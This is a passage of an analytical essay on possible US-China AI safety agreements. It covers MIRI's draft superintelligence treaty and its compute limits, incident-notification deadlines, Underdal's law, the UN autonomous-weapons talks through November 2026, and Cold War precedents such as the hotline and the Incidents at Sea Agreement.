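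Even then, American officials would learn little from a Chinese model's pass on a Chinese test unless they knew how hard the test was. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, proposes that engineers from both countries use an international standards committee, on which they already work together, to agree on how to measure dangerous abilities. Only about two dozen organisations develop the most advanced models, so the two governments could reach nearly all of them. But a measurement standard would not oblige anyone to hold back a model with dangerous abilities.

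The 72-hour deadline has a similar gap. If the clock starts when a company learns of an incident, the deadline never applies to a company that fails to notice one, as happened with OpenAI during the attack on Hugging Face. Companies would therefore also need a duty to monitor for incidents, and inspectors or auditors would have to check that they do.

ICT4Peace, which co-hosted the plan's launch in Geneva in July 2026, says the heads of several humanitarian and civil society organisations supported the plan. They can press governments to adopt it but cannot commit governments to it. Of the five alternatives, this plan probably has the best chance of spreading without a summit, because each country can adopt most of it alone.

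### Limits negotiated from an American lead

Before the May 2026 summit, McGuire argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not accept meaningful limits as long as it believed it could catch up. He estimated that China was about eight months behind. He thought tighter chip controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months, since China would make only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power that year as American firms. Beijing might then accept limits on its own AI in return for even modest limits on American AI.

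McGuire does not say what those limits should be. In one example, from China Books Review's *Before parity*, the developer of a new model that goes far enough beyond existing ones would wait while others improved their defences. China would promise to do the same if one of its models ever overtook America's. At first only the United States would have to wait. A two-month wait would use up a quarter of an eight-month lead if it delayed development, and less if it delayed only release.

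Verification problems make McGuire's plan less convincing. He says that an agreement would be impossible to verify today, but that if China were far behind, it would comply for fear that superior American models would detect a violation. He does not explain how those models would find a secret project. China would also need to check on the United States, and a wider gap would presumably make that harder.

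A wider lead might push Beijing to negotiate, but it also gives Washington less reason to do so. The race example showed that a government that expects to win can prefer racing even when it sees some danger of disaster, so Washington could decide that it has no need to negotiate.

Triolo objects that the pressure could end the talks. Responding to a similar proposal from Anthropic, he wrote that the company had not explained why cooperation on safety would survive a harsher campaign to hold China back (Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*). Trump and Xi later reached an understanding in Shenzhen on military AI despite the new chip rules, but it required too little of China to show that Beijing would accept real limits under pressure.

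McGuire had also predicted that nuclear weapons were probably "a class of one", because neither country would willingly give up AI's advantages in any other military field. Bessent's account of Shenzhen seems to contradict him. But China has not published that rule, and it may still allow a great deal of automation, so McGuire's prediction has not clearly failed.

When he later said that the September results might be close to the most the relationship could bear, he was talking about present conditions. He did not say that rivals can never do better.

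### A ban on developing superintelligence

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published the draft treaty that Scher had described in his talk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out its main rules:

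- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.
- Inspectors check how the chips are used, and the United States and China also rely on their own intelligence services.
- Governments restrict research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the rules harder to verify.
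- An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, governs the agreement.

The ceiling is very low, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP at which several governments consider extra scrutiny. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the ceiling allows. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on DeepSeek-R1's scale.

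The rule on chips makes the ceiling harder to evade. If each H100 carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, an unmonitored group of 16 would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The same group could reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days, so the rule gives much less protection against unapproved runs below the ceiling.

MIRI's *Summary* adds that the council would act by unanimous consent. A technical body under it would update the thresholds, and its director could make emergency changes lasting up to 30 days. Countries could ask for inspections at short notice, and would have to give 12 months' warning before leaving. If someone tried to build superintelligence, other countries could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, attack the facility.

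### Why its authors reject weaker measures

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict how much training will produce a dangerous ability. A rule that applies only once the ability appears may therefore come too late, because governments would then have to control every copy of the model as well as future training. Most bans on uses and behaviours have this weakness, since they leave developers free to build more capable systems.

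A compute ceiling alone would not be enough either. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level every year. To keep the same margin of safety, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall from 16 to less than one after three years. MIRI estimates that one H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, so inspectors would soon have to worry about ordinary PCs. The draft restricts research to slow the fall in computing needed.

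Scher and colleagues also doubt that one or two countries could stop alone. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

This reasoning is sound if superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe and developers could build it soon. Someone who doubts either point can reasonably prefer a weaker agreement, since the draft would give up many of AI's benefits to prevent a disaster that might not happen. Even if the authors are right on both points, a weaker agreement could be worth having if it gained time or prepared the way for theirs.

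Scher and colleagues admit that there is no political will for their draft. They also accept that verification could leak secrets, that the United States would lose its lead, and that the rules might fail if someone learned to build advanced AI with far fewer chips. Enforcement is also doubtful. According to MIRI's summary, the council approves short-notice inspections and acts by unanimous consent, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. A threat to bomb a data centre is also much less credible against a country with nuclear weapons than against a small one.

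MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole draft at once. In its suggested first stage, the United States and China would jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. Both would begin to track their own chips and share limited information. They would next set up secure channels and give advance notice of large training runs, and then negotiate limits.

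MIRI's path therefore begins with something close to a bright line, while MacCarthy and Schonander would leave red lines until after a long period of technical exchange. The record of similar promises is a reason for caution. When Xi visited the United States in 2015, the two governments agreed not to steal trade secrets through hacking. ChinaTalk calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable. A pledge on critical infrastructure would also be hard to enforce, because a government can deny responsibility for a cyberattack more easily than for an explosion in the atmosphere.

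### What would count as achievable?

"Achievable" can mean acceptable to the present leaders, acceptable after a shock, or acceptable once verification improves. The table gives a rough judgement for each proposal, with bright lines on military AI for comparison.

| Proposal | Present leaders | After a shock | Once verification improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of safety methods | Yes, in principle | Likely, unless each blames the other | Little change |
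| Incident notification | Yes, in principle, but without details | Likely, unless each blames the other | Little change |
| Bright lines on military AI | Yes for nuclear launch; unclear for other operations | Plausible | More credible, if armies accept the checks |
| Common tests and deadlines | As separate national rules | Plausible as a joint rule | More likely |
| Modest limits on capabilities | Unlikely | Possible | Possible, if the leading country wants limits |
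| Ban on developing superintelligence | No | Only after a very severe shock | Not without much greater fear as well |

The best evidence of what the present leaders would agree to is what they have already accepted. According to The Straits Times, Bessent expects the two sides to share methods for keeping human judgement in command and for testing models. Trump resisted new guardrails in September. He sounded more open to regulation after Shenzhen, according to Frudd, but has not said what he would accept.

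A Chinese specialist quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China wants both sides to share their methods for testing models and reporting incidents, but says China would reject a framework that the United States defined alone. Her list of suitable topics also includes red lines for AI in nuclear command, so her position leaves room for both exchange and bright lines.

A shock could change what leaders accept. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and that the company would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this the turning point that restarted the US-China talks. If that announcement and the later attack on Hugging Face influenced the two governments, they led to talks and a plan for alerts, but not to limits on what either could build.

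A worse shock might lead rivals to agree on more. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* credits the Cuban missile crisis and large nuclear tests with pushing governments toward the 1963 test ban treaty. McGuire writes that nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow achieved nothing substantive before the missile crisis, but he considers it reckless to wait for a similar crisis over AI. He somewhat overstates the history, since the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which both countries signed, banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica.

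Shocks can also end cooperation. China cut back contacts after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and ChinaTalk reports a similar retreat after a US spy plane collided with a Chinese jet. If an American AI agent shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing might well treat it as an attack. A disaster that hurt both countries, or that neither could blame on the other, would be more likely to lead them to agree on limits. The two governments would also need a plan ready, which is one reason MIRI has drafted a treaty it does not expect them to sign soon.

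Better verification would mainly help the more demanding proposals. If a sealed device could confirm how a data centre used its chips without revealing anything else, both governments could accept a compute limit at less risk to their secrets. But a government that expected to win the race might still refuse, even if it could check that its rival was keeping the limit.

Verification may also have to improve quickly. If researchers take five years to develop reliable tools and efficiency triples every year, inspectors will then need to find groups of chips 243 times smaller than those that matter today.

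## Does a minimal agreement use up the effort a broader one would need?

A joint limit on training compute would probably take years to negotiate and expose both governments to criticism at home. Critics of minimal agreements say that a weak agreement uses up some of the limited diplomatic capital governments have for such work. That capital includes attention, concessions and domestic support, and a government can run short of one while it has plenty of another. The table separates four ways a weak agreement might hinder a stronger one.

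| Possible harm | What would show it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders and senior officials run out of time | Stronger proposals wait while the same people work on the weak text | Rivals conclude several agreements within a few months |
| A government pays for the weak text with concessions it needs later | A trade, such as looser chip controls in return for a sentence on AI | Neither side gave anything up for the text |
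| Consensus lets the least willing party set the terms | Drafts get weaker as a few states object, though most want more | The same forum, with the same rule, produces a strong text |
| A signed text lets governments say the matter is settled | Officials cite the text when they refuse to go further | They refused just as firmly before the text existed |

Critics often add that bright lines forbid only what neither side wanted. If so, neither government can have conceded much, which fits poorly with the charge that a minimal agreement uses up the concessions a broader one would need. Such a ban could still take up leaders' time or make a problem look solved. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, worries that symbolic declarations at AI summits give false reassurance and obscure the need for enforceable rules. This is plausible, but she names no government that refused a binding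 rule because it had already signed a declaration, and she accepts that voluntary commitments matter in the early stages of regulation.

### Underdal's law

The political scientist Arild Underdal argued in a 1980 study of north-east Atlantic fisheries that an agreement that needs the consent of every important party will go no further than the least enthusiastic one wants. He called this the "law of the least ambitious program".

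Suppose five states are negotiating a percentage cut in their stocks of a weapon. They would accept cuts of up to 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, and each prefers the largest cut it can accept. If all five have to agree, the result is 10 per cent. If the three most willing states go ahead without the others, they can agree on 50 per cent.

Which result is better depends on who owns the weapons. If all five states have equal stocks, the coalition removes more, as in the pollution example from Downs and colleagues. If the two reluctant states own 80 per cent of the weapons, either approach removes 10 per cent of the total. If they own more than that, the weak consensus removes more.

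Underdal's law also assumes that the parties judge the measure only on its merits. The other four states might persuade the least willing one to accept 30 per cent by offering it something else, such as trade or technology. The United States and China cannot form a coalition without each other, so an exchange like this is their main way to reach an agreement stronger than the less willing side wants. Concessions are therefore worth saving for such an agreement, if someone is prepared to negotiate it.

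### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks on autonomous weapons are the clearest recent example of bargaining by consensus. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

In 2013 the parties agreed to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then set up a formal expert group but could not agree to negotiate a treaty. The United States and Russia blocked a push for binding limits in 2018 (Klare, 2018, *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban ‘Killer Robots’*). A review conference in December 2021 also ended without a conclusive agreement (Klare, 2022, *Conference Makes No Progress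 on Robotic Weapons*).

In 2023 the parties asked the expert group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). States that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one could both accept this wording.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus in September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the report's description of the weapons and its statement that the law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and some other states had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final text no longer mentioned ethics, the design and development of weapons, or whether their behaviour is predictable and reliable.

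The results are very different in the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. In 2024, 161 states backed a resolution on these weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in the Assembly's First Committee for a resolution calling for negotiations. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. Nine states abstained, including China, which says it will support a binding instrument when conditions are ripe. The Assembly can recommend negotiations but cannot force a state to join a treaty.

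### The 2026 review conference

The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, and no other state supported it (IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*). Brazil and six other countries had proposed negotiations on rules to keep weapons under human control.

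After talks through the night of 20 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years. The expert group will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

Participants disagreed about the value of this outcome. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). Activists accused military powers such as Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, put some of the blame on diplomats, whom he called "very slow".

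Diplomats said that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while American delegates had looked for a text that everyone could accept (Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*). IBTimes UK lists France and Germany among the countries that wanted a timetable for binding rules, but Antena 3 says they preferred a non-binding agreement.

The United States defended its position in a working paper of 4 November. It argued that governments could adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changed, and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians. But its plan allowed five years to write the rules, which is slow for an approach whose main supposed advantage is speed.

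### What did the weak mandates prevent?

Consensus clearly weakened the texts in Geneva. But the outcome was slightly more ambitious than the American proposal, since it allowed two years instead of five and left a treaty possible. Underdal's law may be a little too pessimistic when only a few states are reluctant and they do not want to be blamed for a collapse.

A consensus rule does not always produce a weak text. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers, a protocol to the same convention, succeeded because few armed forces cared much about keeping such lasers. By contrast, several armed forces now have large programmes for autonomous weapons.

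Some evidence also suggests that the talks held back work elsewhere. Human Rights Watch (2019) objected to a proposal to spend two more years on a "framework" and warned that willing states would take the issue to another forum. Those states had still not begun treaty negotiations outside the convention when the talks were extended for another two years in 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2024) complained that a few states had weakened that year's General Assembly resolution so that formal work on an instrument would stay inside the convention. As long as the talks continued, opponents of work elsewhere could say that the issue already had a forum.

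The talks took up little working time, though. The expert group was to meet for ten days a year, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, reported that the parties' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes. The talks lacked the consent of the main military powers, and a busier schedule would not have secured it.

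A weak result can also push willing states to act on their own. In 1996 the parties to the convention tightened its rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban, which they signed in December 1997. After the convention failed to deal with cluster munitions, Norway started a similar process that led to a treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that works on AI risk, said after the 2026 conference that "we must take the issue elsewhere". A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three countries would leave out some of the armies that matter most, as does the coalition in the example whose members own few of the weapons.

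The American delegation's behavior is the closest thing to evidence that a minimal agreement lets governments call a matter settled. According to Antena 3, the delegation told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that same week, but it remained reluctant to accept a treaty. The Shenzhen understanding can't have caused this reluctance, because Washington had opposed binding limits since at least 2018. At most, the understanding gave American diplomats a better answer to their critics.

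The talks are also an imperfect test of the critics' charge, because 13 years of them produced no ban, not even a narrow one. They show the drawbacks of seeking everyone's consent more than those of signing a bright line.

### What did Washington and Beijing pay for their understandings?

At the Shenzhen summit, Trump and Xi discussed AI alongside drug control, sales of American farm goods and a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of trade on each side. Their trade truce was due to end on 10 January 2027, and China's suspension of its ban on mineral exports was about to expire (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Taiwan and advanced chips, which divide the two governments more deeply than any of these issues, also compete for the leaders' attention.

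Bessent handles both the trade talks and the AI dialogue, so if the November tariffs delayed the next round of AI talks, trade took time from those talks. There is no sign that the military understanding took time from a stronger AI agreement, since neither government is known to have proposed one.

Trump made one concession before the summit when he put off tougher chip limits. "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there," he told reporters, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. His remark suggests that he wanted to keep the visit friendly, and he did not link the delay to AI safety. A milder chip rule that Washington had already announced took effect on the day of the talks.

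China extended its suspension of the mineral ban five days after the summit, but the trade truce is enough to explain that. The tariff cuts still had no start date. A private deal is possible, but no public evidence shows that either side gave anything up for the AI understandings. Washington is unlikely to have conceded much for a sentence that Beijing did not publish.

A government also can't save all its diplomatic influence for later, as the charge assumes it can, because some of it expires. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and the economist Guo Shan told CNA that this had reduced Trump's ability to deliver on his promises. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects a more confrontational period once the new Congress meets in January. If they are right, Trump would gain little by holding back in December in the hope of a better agreement in 2027.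 Critics could reply that he should use the remaining weeks to seek a stronger agreement. That is good advice if Beijing would consider one, but no stronger proposal is publicly under discussion.

### Can a small agreement make the next one easier?

Supporters say small agreements create diplomatic capital as well as use it, because they produce working contacts, shared terms and officials who want the arrangement to succeed. Chatham House, a British think tank, allows for this even though it expects serious AI governance only after a crisis. It warns that negotiating by consensus can water down an agreement, but says it also signals a willingness to talk and helps further cooperation.

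The UN talks produced some capital of this kind. The experts' report gave governments a common description of autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch thought the text was a good enough basis for negotiations. In September 2025, 42 states jointly called for negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 in favour, but the states whose consent mattered most were still not persuaded.

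American and Soviet experience is a closer match, since it involved two rivals. During the Cuban missile crisis, important messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. It prohibited nothing and required neither side to trust the other. Negotiators settled the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty the following month, so the hotline evidently did not use up the effort they needed for a broader agreement. But the hotline may not have helped them reach it, because fear after the missile crisis could have produced both agreements.

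The hotline proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, when leaders used it to help each superpower understand what the other's forces were doing. In 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite links, which improved the equipment without widening the scope of the arrangement.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is stronger evidence. American and Soviet warships had harassed each other for years, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with two Soviet ships on successive days. The agreement told commanders to stay clear of the other side's formations and not to simulate attacks. The two navies did most of the negotiating, so it took little of the leaders' time. Their representatives signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972, a day before Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the treaty on missile defences. A small agreement and a much larger one could proceed together.

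Naval officers from both countries then met regularly to review incidents. In 1973 the two governments extended some of the protection to civilian ships, and in 1989 they signed a similar agreement for their armed forces more generally. The contacts largely survived the bad relations of the early 1980s. But the Soviet Union walked out of the missile talks in 1983, so the navies' good working relations did not carry over to nuclear weapons. Small agreements seem to help most with further agreements on the same subject, among the same people.

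Washington and Beijing have had less success with contacts of this kind. Their armed forces have held talks on safety at sea under a 1998 agreement. China cancelled the talks in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. Beijing has tended to suspend military talks to show displeasure, and it could suspend contacts on AI for the same reason. Such contacts also need stable counterparts. Guo told CNA that Washington's internal fight over chips had left China unsure whom to talk to, and that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely.

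### Clauses that would leave room for more

The Incidents at Sea Agreement lasted partly because of its terms. It required yearly consultations, set up a committee to study whether ships and aircraft should keep fixed distances from each other, and renewed automatically every three years. Washington and Beijing could add similar clauses to a minimal AI agreement. The table shows how these might look if both governments published Bessent's rule on major military actions. The wording and dates are illustrative.

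| Clause | Possible wording | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review date | "The two governments will review this rule by 30 June 2027." | Either side can use the review to weaken the rule or to demand something unrelated |
| Named next topic | "The review will decide which operations count as major." | A government that wants to avoid the topic may refuse to sign |
| Technical working group | "Experts from both countries will report on this question before the review." | It needs scarce staff, may expose secrets and gives leaders a reason to postpone decisions |
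| Expiry clause | "This rule will lapse after two years unless both governments renew it." | A useful ban may disappear during a quarrel about something else |

A review clause does not make governments want a broader agreement, and one without a named topic would probably achieve little here, because two governments that dislike a question can hold a review and never raise it. The UN mandate of 2023 brought all the parties together, but because it left the topic vague, they still disagreed three years later about whether they were writing a treaty. The naval agreement named its topic, and although the two sides never agreed on fixed distances, the rest of the agreement did not depend on them.

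A working group could at least sort out facts while the leaders were busy with tariffs. In Geneva the experts had to adopt their report by consensus, so a few states could remove points that most others supported. American and Chinese experts could instead publish separate opinions where they disagreed, so that neither government could veto the other's findings. But the report might turn into a public argument and make officials more guarded.

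An expiry clause puts pressure on both sides only if both would miss the agreement. Both would miss the trade truce, because tariffs and mineral bans hurt both economies. But the nuclear rule of 2024 requires so little of either government that neither would concede much to renew it. Letting it lapse would also interrupt the record of compliance that, according to Schelling, strengthens a rule over time. It would make more sense to leave the nuclear rule without an expiry date and put one on the working group, so that the experts have to produce something useful or disband.
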